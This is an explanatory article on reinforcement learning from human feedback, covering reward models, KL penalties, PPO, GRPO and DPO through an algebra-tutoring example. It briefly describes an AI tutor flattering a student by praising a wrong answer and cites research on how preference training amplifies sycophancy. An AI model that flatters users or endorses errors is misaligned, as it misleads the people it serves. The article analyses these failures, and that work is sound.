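# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and its limits in education

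## What RLHF is for, and what makes a reply a teaching response

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. For a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, the method has three steps. Raters compare replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on those choices to score any reply with a single number. Finally, they train the language model to write replies that score well. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made the method famous, and RLHF is now a standard part of turning a model that only predicts text into an assistant.

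Students use these assistants for homework. A student who asks about an equation gets a reply from a model that learned, in part, to write what raters approved of. A teacher also wants the reply to help the student solve the next problem alone. These two aims often agree, but when they conflict, training on preferences may make the model a worse tutor.

### Predicting text and imitating answers

A language model begins by learning to predict. In this stage, pretraining, developers run it over a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters so that it gives high probability to whatever comes next. The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a piece of one. For a text of tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_T$, training minimises the loss

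$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to each token that did in fact follow.

The resulting model continues text, which is different from answering questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because such questions often come in lists. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives this example and a real one. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, was given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with an executive order, a gambling law and some facts about the calendar of 2009. The model had learned the answer, but nothing in its training had favoured giving it and stopping. *Training language models to follow instructions with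 human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

The next stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written to a range of prompts. The loss is the same as before but counts only the tokens of the answer. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. After this stage, a model asked for the capital of France outputs that it is Paris and then stops.

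Imitating written answers still gives the model no measure of how good an answer is. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons, the simplest being that the loss does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones. Suppose a written answer contains the words "so x = 4". A model that splits its probability evenly between "so" and "thus" has a loss of −log 0.5, about 0.69, for that token. Splitting it evenly between "4" and "5" gives the same loss, although "5" would mislead a student and "thus" would not. Imitation also pulls the model towards every example in the set, including the poor ones. Finally, the model learns by continuing text that people wrote but must later continue its own, so an early mistake can lead to a situation that no example covered.

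More and better examples help with all of this, but they cannot provide a comparison. Each example shows one acceptable answer to a prompt, without showing whether another fluent answer would have been better, worse, or about as good. RLHF works on whole replies, and as Lambert notes, it also shows the model what to avoid.

### From simulated robots to chat assistants

RLHF relies on people's comparisons because judging an output is easier than producing one. Most people can tell a good summary from a bad one faster than they can write a good one, and there are some tasks they could not demonstrate at all. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to train systems on tasks where people can recognise success but not necessarily achieve it themselves. Learning from human ratings was already some years old, and their contribution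 was to reduce the human effort enough to make it practical for large neural networks.

The experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which showed the better behaviour, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. An algorithm fitted a reward function to these choices while the robot or game player trained to increase the predicted reward. People judged less than 1% of what the system did. In the best-known result, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, without anyone writing a formula for the movement. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* puts the feedback at 900 bits, or about 900 either-or choices.

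Stiennon and colleagues carried the method over to language, with summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of their smaller RLHF model to the human-written ones in the dataset 61% of the time. A model ten times its size, trained by imitation alone, managed 43%. Then came InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write and compare answers to the sort of requests that customers were sending to OpenAI, and the raters preferred the output of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. That is a striking margin to overcome, and it explains why other companies took the method up. (Ouyang and colleagues count imitation as their first step and put the collecting of comparisons and the fitting of the reward model together as their second. The procedure is the same.)

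Two details of that work matter for teaching. It states that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly its raters and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly. It also defines a helpful model as one that helps users solve their task. That is enough for someone who wants an email rewritten, but a student often does a task, such as solving for x, only in order to learn.

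RLHF is now only one stage of the training that follows pretraining. Lambert places it between imitation and a newer stage in which the model is rewarded for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. This newer training makes models much better at algebra, but checking that an answer is correct doesn't settle whether a tutor should give it.

### What makes a reply teach

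A teaching response is a reply meant to help the student do something unaided later. This purpose defines it, so the same words may be a teaching response in one setting and a plain answer in another. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) want a language model to change from an assistant into a tutor that guides students towards building a correct solution themselves. They call this pedagogical alignment.

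The main tool for it is scaffolding, temporary help that lets a student take the next step. *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) gave the word its first extended treatment, in a study of an adult helping young children to build a tower of blocks. The adult handles the parts of the task beyond the child and leaves the child to concentrate on the rest. *The Metaphor of Scaffolding* (Stone, 1998) explains where the comparison with building fails. A builder needs the same scaffold again for the next house of the same design, but a child who has had good help should need less of it next time, because the help supported the child's understanding of the task rather than the tower itself.

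Scaffolding has limits. Wood and colleagues held that a child must be able to recognise a solution before being able to produce one, so a hint doesn't help someone who has no idea what it points to. Their list of ways to help includes demonstrating a solution, and modern classifications of tutoring moves also include giving one away. In *MathDial*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2023) had experienced teachers tutor a language model that played a student with a typical mistake, and they sorted what the teachers wrote into moves. "Focus" steers the student towards the next step ("So what should you do next?"), "probing" asks about the idea behind it, and "telling" gives away a strategy or an answer. Telling was the rarest move, but it grew more common as conversations went on and students got stuck. The teachers estimated that they cleared up the confusion in almost 89% of conversations, about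 75% mainly through scaffolding and about 14% by revealing most of the answer.

A tutor can tell a student things without fault, but giving away the solution that the student was meant to find is a failure called answer leakage. When Macina and colleagues asked the ChatGPT of 2023 to act as a tutor, it revealed the solution 66% of the time. That model is long out of date, but *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) still describes a possible conflict between trained helpfulness and guiding a student gradually.

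Judging whether any of this works requires measuring the student's learning gain, which is an improvement on work the student does without help, either at once or after a delay. Stone's review includes an early example of how easy it is to measure this badly. In 1978 Wood and two colleagues taught 32 three-year-olds to assemble a block puzzle. For some of the children, the experimenter made each piece of help slightly more or less explicit, depending on how the child had coped with the previous one. Those children did best when they later worked alone. But Stone observes that the result is ambiguous because nobody had tested the children beforehand, so the groups may have differed from the start. In a later experiment, 29 children were tested both before and after the teaching, on puzzles other than the one they had practised, and the carefully adjusted help again led to more progress.

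Both conditions, a starting point and work without help, are easy to lose when the student is a program. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues compare how often a simulated student solves a problem before and after talking to the tutor, but the student can still see the conversation during the second attempt. A tutor that stated the answer would therefore score well, which is one reason they penalise leaking the answer separately. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) makes the same distinction for research on tutors in general. Even if a new prompt or model changes the help that students receive, researchers need separate evidence to show that the change improves learning.

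RLHF trains a model to give replies that a person judges to be good on reading them, while teaching aims at what a student can do later. A rater who watched the clip of the robot could see whether it had landed its backflip, but a rater choosing between teaching responses cannot see their effect on the student, because it has not happened yet. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem that the reward model learns from human approval, not from any record of what was in fact good, and that raters cannot give informed feedback about things they are not shown. Raters do not necessarily judge teaching badly, since an experienced teacher may predict rather well what a reply will do for a student. The central question is how far training can rely on such predictions.

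### One equation and three replies

A student is solving 2(x + 3) = 14. The student writes 2x + 3 = 14 on the next line and concludes that x = 5.5. The right answer is 4. The 2 multiplies both terms in the bracket, so the second line should have been 2x + 6 = 14. Everything after that line is sound, as 2x + 3 = 14 really does give 5.5. There is one mistake, and it is a mistake about what brackets mean. Three replies are possible:

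- Reply A gives the full corrected solution: the 2 multiplies the x and the 3, so 2x + 6 = 14, 2x = 8 and x = 4.
- Reply B asks a question: "Look at your second line. What does the 2 in front of the bracket multiply?"
- Reply C praises the clear working and accepts 5.5 as the answer.

The first student wants to finish the exercise and go to bed. Reply A gives this student what they came for. Reply B requires at least one more exchange, possibly several, and may feel like an obstacle. Reply C ends the session soonest and most pleasantly, but the student unknowingly hands in a wrong answer.

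Another student writes the same two lines but has a test next week. The test will have a different equation, perhaps 3(x − 2) = 15, so the answer 4 won't help. This student needs the rule about the bracket. Reply A states the rule, and the student may well learn it by comparing the correction with the original line, but not by just copying down the last line. Reply B makes the student look for the rule, and a student who finds it has done once, with a hint, what the test will require. Reply B can also fail if the student answers "the x". That answer shows the tutor exactly where the trouble is, but the student still needs another question or an explanation. Reply C does the most damage here because it confirms the misunderstanding that the test will expose.

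The student's own wishes complicate this further. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* criticises the usual tests of AI tutors for assuming that student and tutor both want to work through the difficulty together. The student who wants to go to bed does not want that, and may ignore Reply B or ask again for the answer.

A rater comparing the three replies should reject C, because putting 5.5 back into the original equation gives 17, though a rater in a hurry might not check. A is complete and correct, while B is short and leaves the exercise unfinished. Which of these two is better depends on whether the student is asking because of a deadline or a test, and on what the student would do next, and the rater can't learn either from the text.

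## How preference judgements become a reward score

A rater compares only Reply A and Reply B, but the reward model must also score replies that no rater has seen. A statistical formula makes this possible by converting the share of votes each reply receives into a distance between their scores.

### Collecting the comparisons

Companies publish little about this work. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. InstructGPT remains the best-known historical case. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a current example, a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA.

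The prompts come mostly from real users. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took them from customers who tried an earlier version on a test page and were warned that the company might train on what they typed. It kept at most 200 prompts per user and removed personal details. Raters wrote the rest, because the first version had to be trained before customers were sending many instructions. The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, 26,584 of them from customers. Wang and colleagues drew theirs from two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT. Nearly half are general requests, and the others cover science, programming and 13 languages besides English. Neither OpenAI nor Wang and colleagues set out to collect tutoring prompts.

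One or more models then write the replies. Ouyang and colleagues sampled four to nine per prompt, mostly from the model trained by imitation and some from versions already trained with reinforcement learning. For HelpSteer3, two different models from a pool of 17 each wrote one reply. Lambert reports that preference data works best when the replies come from the model in training or a close relative, because models differ in how they write. Raters can only pick the best of the replies they see, and all of those may be wrong. If a careful rater sees only Reply A (the full solution) and Reply C (praise for a wrong answer), they pick A, and the dataset records nothing about the guiding question in Reply B.

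OpenAI's raters first looked at each reply alone. They gave it an overall mark from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. No item on the form concerned what the user would learn. The raters then ranked all the replies to the prompt, with ties allowed. While producing training data, they had to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but OpenAI reversed that order for the final evaluations. In borderline cases in those evaluations, raters had to imagine which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task.

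Three to five of HelpSteer3's more than 6,400 raters judged each comparison. They scored the pair from −3 (the first reply is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or marked both replies as invalid. They also explained their choice in 10 to 50 words. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and all raters could search the web but not use a language model.

Wang and colleagues then reduced these answers to one number per comparison. They threw out any comparison in which a rater had found neither reply valid, and kept the three ratings that agreed best. If those three were more than two points apart, they dropped the comparison. Otherwise, they rounded the average. Suppose five raters give +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3. The first three agree best and average 1.67, so the result is +2. The two raters who preferred the other reply do not affect the result. Wang and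 colleagues kept comparisons that came out at 0 in the public release, but did not train the reward models on them.

Preference judgements can train a better reward model when raters have more information and tools. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same raters label three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, and trained a reward model on each. When raters saw only the conversation and the two replies, the model's average score on a group of benchmarks rose 0.4 points above its starting level. It rose 1.1 points when raters also had notes on the type of task and the qualities a good answer needed, and 3.2 points when they followed a strict checking procedure and used tools such as search engines as well. A note on whether the student has a deadline or a test might similarly help raters of teaching responses, though the experiment did not cover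 teaching.

Careful human labelling is slow, and Lambert estimates that a smaller data contract costs around $500,000. Liu and colleagues therefore had language models do most of the labelling, guided by examples that people had checked, and this produced 26 million usable pairs.

### Why raters compare instead of giving marks

Marks out of ten are hard to compare across raters because some raters are stricter than others, though marks seem to carry more information than a choice between two replies. A strict rater might give Reply A a 6 and Reply B a 5, while a generous one gives them 9 and 8. Both prefer A, but the generous rater's mark for B is higher than the strict rater's mark for A, so pooling their marks mixes up the quality of the replies with the strictness of the raters. A comparison removes that problem, because a rater's general strictness affects both replies equally. Liu and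 colleagues faced an extreme version of the problem because they had both people and language models labelling the same kind of data. They knew of work in which single marks had done better, but they could not hold both kinds of rater to one standard.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from relative judgements of this kind to two independent papers from 2011. Developers still use marks as extra information alongside comparisons, and some convert the marks into comparisons by pairing the highest-marked reply with a lower-marked one.

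Ranking also saves raters time, because putting four replies in order gives six pairwise comparisons, and putting nine in order gives 36. This is how the 33,207 InstructGPT prompts produced about ten times as many comparisons.

### From choices to scores

The reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Ouyang and colleagues took a model with 6 billion parameters and replaced its last layer, which produces the probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number. The model reads the prompt and the reply together, then outputs this number as the score.

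To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two replies A and B to the same prompt,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, $e$ is the constant 2.718…, and $P$ is the probability that a rater chooses A. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 points wins 95% of the time.

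The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a score of 2 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scale so that answers written by the raters averaged 0.

At the start of training, the scores are close to arbitrary too. The developers improve them by minimising the loss

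$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Each entry in the dataset $D$ consists of a prompt $x$, the reply $y_w$ that the rater preferred and the reply $y_l$ that the rater rejected. $\theta$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, and $r_\theta(x, y)$ is the score the model gives to reply $y$ for prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset. As with the loss for predicting text, this loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the actual outcome, which here is the rater's choice.

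If the model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, the loss for that pair is 0.13. If it scores them equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the winner 2 points below, the loss is 2.13. Training widens the gap in the winner's favour. The size of the loss gradient with respect to that gap is one minus the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. This is 0.88 for the pair in the wrong order and 0.12 for the pair in the right order, so the model learns mostly from the pairs it ranks wrongly.

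Take the three replies to the student who solved 2(x + 3) = 14 and got 5.5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of raters prefer the full solution A to the guiding question B. Write $d$ for the gap $r_A - r_B$. The average loss on this pair is $-0.7 \log \sigma(d) - 0.3 \log \sigma(-d)$, which is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 0.7$. That gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

The fraction is the odds of A winning, 7 to 3, so the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds. Suppose also that 80% prefer B to the misplaced praise in C. Then $r_B - r_C = \ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. If we set C's score to zero, B scores about 1.4 and A about 2.2.

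These scores also imply that the odds of A beating C are 7/3 times 4, or about 9.3 to 1. The model therefore predicts that 90% of raters would prefer A to C, even if no rater has compared them. In the same way, it can later score a reply that the policy has just written.

In practice, each pair is judged by far fewer than a hundred raters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that most comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' dataset of Reddit summaries had a single rater. The loss for such a pair depends only on which reply that rater preferred. The reward model can still learn a probability such as 70% because it gives similar scores to similar replies, and over thousands of prompts the raters sometimes chose one kind and sometimes the other.

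### What the fit assumes and discards

The prediction about A and C depends on the assumption that all the choices reflect one scale. Suppose raters do compare A and C, and only 75% prefer A, perhaps because raters in a hurry see two finished-looking answers and pick the friendlier one. No three scores can reproduce 70%, 80% and 75%. With equal numbers of raters on each pair, the best fit misses all three, predicting about 63%, 73% and 82%.

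Preferences can also run in a circle. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, the model fits these votes best by giving all three replies the same score, which predicts an even split for each pair. Such a circle can arise even when every rater is consistent, if their priorities differ and their votes are combined.

The loss also treats every comparison as separate evidence, even though pairs from the same ranking are related, since a rater who puts one reply last settles several of them at once. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, fitting those examples at the expense of new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Lambert describes a problem that is harder to fix, in which a rater's preferences may drift over a long session while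 the model treats early and late judgements alike.

The reward score leaves out much of what a rater knows. One rater may prefer A to B because A states the rule about brackets, and another because B leaves the exercise unfinished. The first reason matters a great deal to a teacher, but the loss records both judgements only as wins for A. The formula does not use the written reasons in HelpSteer3.

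The score also leaves out how strongly raters feel. The gap of 0.85 reflects how many raters prefer A, and it would be the same if all of them found the choice nearly a toss-up. Lambert describes early work at the AI company Anthropic in which raters used an eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced each answer to a win or a loss before training. Wang and colleagues retained information about strength by using a scaled loss function, which gives strong preferences more weight than slight ones.

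The data also don't include what happens after the reply, so the loss would be the same whether or not the student who received Reply B went on to pass the test.

### How well reward models predict people's choices

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons it did not train on. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines this accuracy as the share of pairs in which the chosen reply gets the higher score, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 50%.

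A reward model cannot predict every choice when raters disagree. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, a model with the right scores will still predict only 70% of their individual choices. InstructGPT's reward models were close to such a limit. They predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose judgements they had trained on, and 69.6% for raters outside the training data. OpenAI's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

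A common test today is PPE Preference, which uses about 16,000 choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models. When Liu and colleagues ran the test in 2025, earlier open reward models scored between 59% and 64%, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model acting as a judge, scored 68%. Their own best models reached 77%, and an experimental version reached 80%. They attribute the improvement to better data, since they trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

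Such accuracy is not yet typical. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares about twenty reward models and reports results between 52% and 71% on the same test, though it leaves out the two best models from the 2025 work. The paper's own design, which produces a range of possible scores to avoid hiding disagreement, reached 63%.

Accuracy also depends on the subject. *DualEval* (2026) compares a private reward model with a public one on pairs where people had a clear favourite. The private model predicted 88% of the choices in mathematics but 72% to 74% in the other areas. The public model also did best in mathematics, at 71%. A likely reason is that one of two mathematical answers is often plainly wrong. The mathematics sample had only 120 pairs, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

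For a student with a wrong answer, it matters more whether the reward model can recognise a correct one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this by giving the model four replies to each question, of which usually only one is right. The best model in its ranking, one of those from Liu and colleagues, scored the right reply highest on 78% of the mathematics questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

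The reward model that scores highest on such a test is not always the best one to train with. Malik and colleagues found that a policy can perform much worse when its reward model was built from a different family of language models than the policy, even if that reward model ranks first on the benchmark.

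## How the model is trained to raise its score

A reward model only ranks replies, so developers change what the assistant writes by training the policy. The policy is the language model itself, viewed as a set of probabilities for the replies it could write to a prompt. It begins as a copy of the model that learned by imitation. A second copy, the reference model, normally stays frozen so that developers can measure how much the policy has changed.

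### The objective and its ideal solution

Developers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first part is the average score of the policy's replies. The second is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

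$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the replies that the policy writes. It is zero if the policy still matches the reference model, and it grows as the policy writes more replies that the reference model would rarely have written. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a smaller β means harder optimisation.

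*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those it learned from, so a policy that produces very different replies can get high scores that don't reflect their quality. Second, the penalty keeps replies varied. Without it, the best policy gives the single highest-scoring reply every time, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains.

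With the penalty, the ideal policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big).$$

Each reply's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as updating a belief, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

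This example again uses the student who solved 2(x + 3) = 14 and got 5.5. With the score of the guiding question (B) set to 0, the full solution (A) scores 0.85 and the misplaced praise (C) scores −1.39. Suppose the reference model writes A 30% of the time, B 50% and C 20%. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average score | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.2 |
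|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 50% | 20% | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Ideal policy for β = 1 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Ideal policy for β = 0.2 | 98% | 2% | under 0.01% | 0.83 | 1.08 | −0.25 | 0.61 |
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.85 | 1.20 | −0.35 | 0.61 |

At β = 1, always writing A is worse than not training at all, because the penalty exceeds the gain in score. The best choice is a mixture that mostly removes C. At β = 0.2, always writing A comes within 0.01 of the best possible result, and the guiding question has almost disappeared from the best mixture.

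### How a majority becomes nearly all of the output

In this example, 70% of raters preferred A to B, yet the policy for β = 0.2 writes A about 42 times as often as B. It does so even though the reference model wrote B more often. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that this follows from the objective. If a share $p$ of raters prefers one of two replies, the ideal policy gives that reply a probability proportional to

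$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}.$$

The reward model stores a 7-to-3 majority as the logarithm of the odds, and the ideal policy raises those odds to the power 1/β. The odds become about 69 to 1 at β = 0.2 and about 4,800 to 1 at β = 0.1. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that at β = 0.1, an 80% majority becomes 99.9999% of the output if both answers were equally likely under the reference model.

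The penalty does little to preserve B because of the direction in which it is measured. As *ARMOR* (2026) explains, the policy is penalized for writing replies that are unlikely under the reference model, but not for dropping good replies that the reference model would have written. A policy that always writes A receives a penalty of log(1/0.3), or 1.20, whether the other 70% of the reference model's replies were useful questions or praise for wrong answers. A penalty measured in the opposite direction would be infinite for a policy that never wrote B.

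A large β also has a drawback, because it preserves the reference model's tendencies. Suppose the reference model writes a guiding question 1% of the time and a full solution otherwise, and 80% of raters prefer the question. At β = 1, the ideal policy still asks the question less than 4% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which a very lopsided reference model causes training to discard a minority preference altogether. The paper reports this collapse in experiments with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

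These formulas describe the ideal policy, and real training may stop well short of it. But the loss of variety still appears in practice. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained on preferences to write two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, it kept giving the doctor the same name.

Amplification can also be useful. If the minority votes are mostly raters' mistakes, a policy that follows the majority is better than one that reproduces the mistakes in proportion. Slocum and colleagues make this point about their own training data, in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, probably in large part because of random noise. They propose splitting the KL penalty into two terms, so developers can control variety separately from closeness to the reference model. One setting makes the policy's replies match the raters' shares, apart from the reference model's influence,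 but their models performed best somewhere between that setting and ordinary training. In the equation example, the right setting depends on why 30% of raters chose B. Losing B matters little if they misread the question, but if they were thinking of a student with a test next week, the policy has lost the reply that student needed.

### Trial and error with PPO and GRPO

Developers cannot simply compute the ideal policy, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every reply the model could possibly write. They have to approach it step by step. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works in rounds:

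1. The policy writes replies to a batch of prompts. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts in all at this stage.
2. The reward model scores each finished reply, and the algorithm subtracts the reply's share of the KL penalty, $\beta\,(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$.
3. A further network, the value model, predicts from each point in the reply how high the final result will be. The difference between the result and this prediction is called the advantage, written $A_t$ for token $t$.
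4. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.
5. After a few such adjustments, typically one to four, the updated policy writes new replies and the next round begins.

A large adjustment based on one batch could ruin the model, so PPO limits each round. For every token it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

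where $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The clip function holds this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If ε is 0.2 and a helpful token had a probability of 10%, the algorithm stops pushing it up once it passes 12%. This restricts the change within a round, while the KL penalty restricts the total distance from the reference model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that PPO approximates the ideal policy when it runs nearly to the end with a flexible enough model.

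The value model is usually about as large as the policy, which makes PPO expensive. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does without it. The policy writes several replies to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each score with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

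Every token in a reply gets the same advantage. The KL penalty enters the objective as a separate term.

Suppose the policy answers the equation four times and writes A once, B twice and C once. The average score is −0.135. A gets an advantage of about 1.23, each B gets 0.17 and C gets −1.56, so this round makes the guiding question slightly more probable. Later in training, the group might consist of three As and one B. B is then the worst reply, and its advantage is −1.73. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, B would get the same advantage if it scored only a hundredth of a point below A. If all four replies score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

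*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the scale of one such run, which trained a model to reason. The model's first version wrote 16 replies to each of 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps. DeepSeek set the penalty weight β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the small penalty applied only to changes since the last replacement. Some researchers now use GRPO to train tutors.

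### Best-of-N and DPO

The simplest way to use a reward model, best-of-N selection, involves no training. The model writes N replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. With the reference probabilities above, a user would see A whenever at least one of the N replies is A, which happens 76% of the time for N = 4 and 99.7% for N = 16. Only the order of the scores matters, so A would win just as often if 51% of raters had preferred it instead of 70%. Shapira and colleagues show that increasing N has much the same effect as optimising harder in training, because both shift the output towards whatever is common among high-scoring replies. Lambert reports that the expensive tiers of chat services often use related techniques. Developers can also train the model to imitate the winning replies, a method called rejection sampling that typically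 uses 10 to 30 or more replies per prompt.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on preference judgements without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

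The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels, and with it the sum that nobody could compute. For the table's policy at β = 0.2, the difference between A and B is 0.2 × [log(0.977/0.3) − log(0.023/0.5)], which gives back the gap of 0.85. A policy and its reference model therefore already contain a set of reward scores. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the loss that developers use to fit a reward model:

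$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The symbols are the same as in the reward model's loss, except that $\theta$ now stands for the policy's parameters. Minimising this loss raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones, most strongly for pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Since DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF with a reward model, it amplifies majority preferences in the same way.

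In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO and much easier to run. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning has nevertheless kept an advantage, though it is hard to quantify. One difference is that DPO learns from a fixed collection of replies, whereas PPO and GRPO use new replies that the policy writes during training.

### AI feedback and checkable answers

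All these methods work with judgements from any source, and human raters are no longer the only one. In AI feedback, a language model compares the replies according to written instructions. Rafailov and colleagues describe early versions in which people contributed little more than those instructions. Anthropic calls its method Constitutional AI, after the list of principles it wrote for its assistant, Claude.

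DeepSeek used AI feedback to train its R1 model to be helpful. Its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair of replies four times, with the replies in random order because AI judges can favour a reply for its position. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and ensured the preferred replies were not generally longer than the rejected ones. This left 66,000 pairs for training the reward model. DeepSeek trained a separate safety model on replies to 106,000 prompts, with each reply marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

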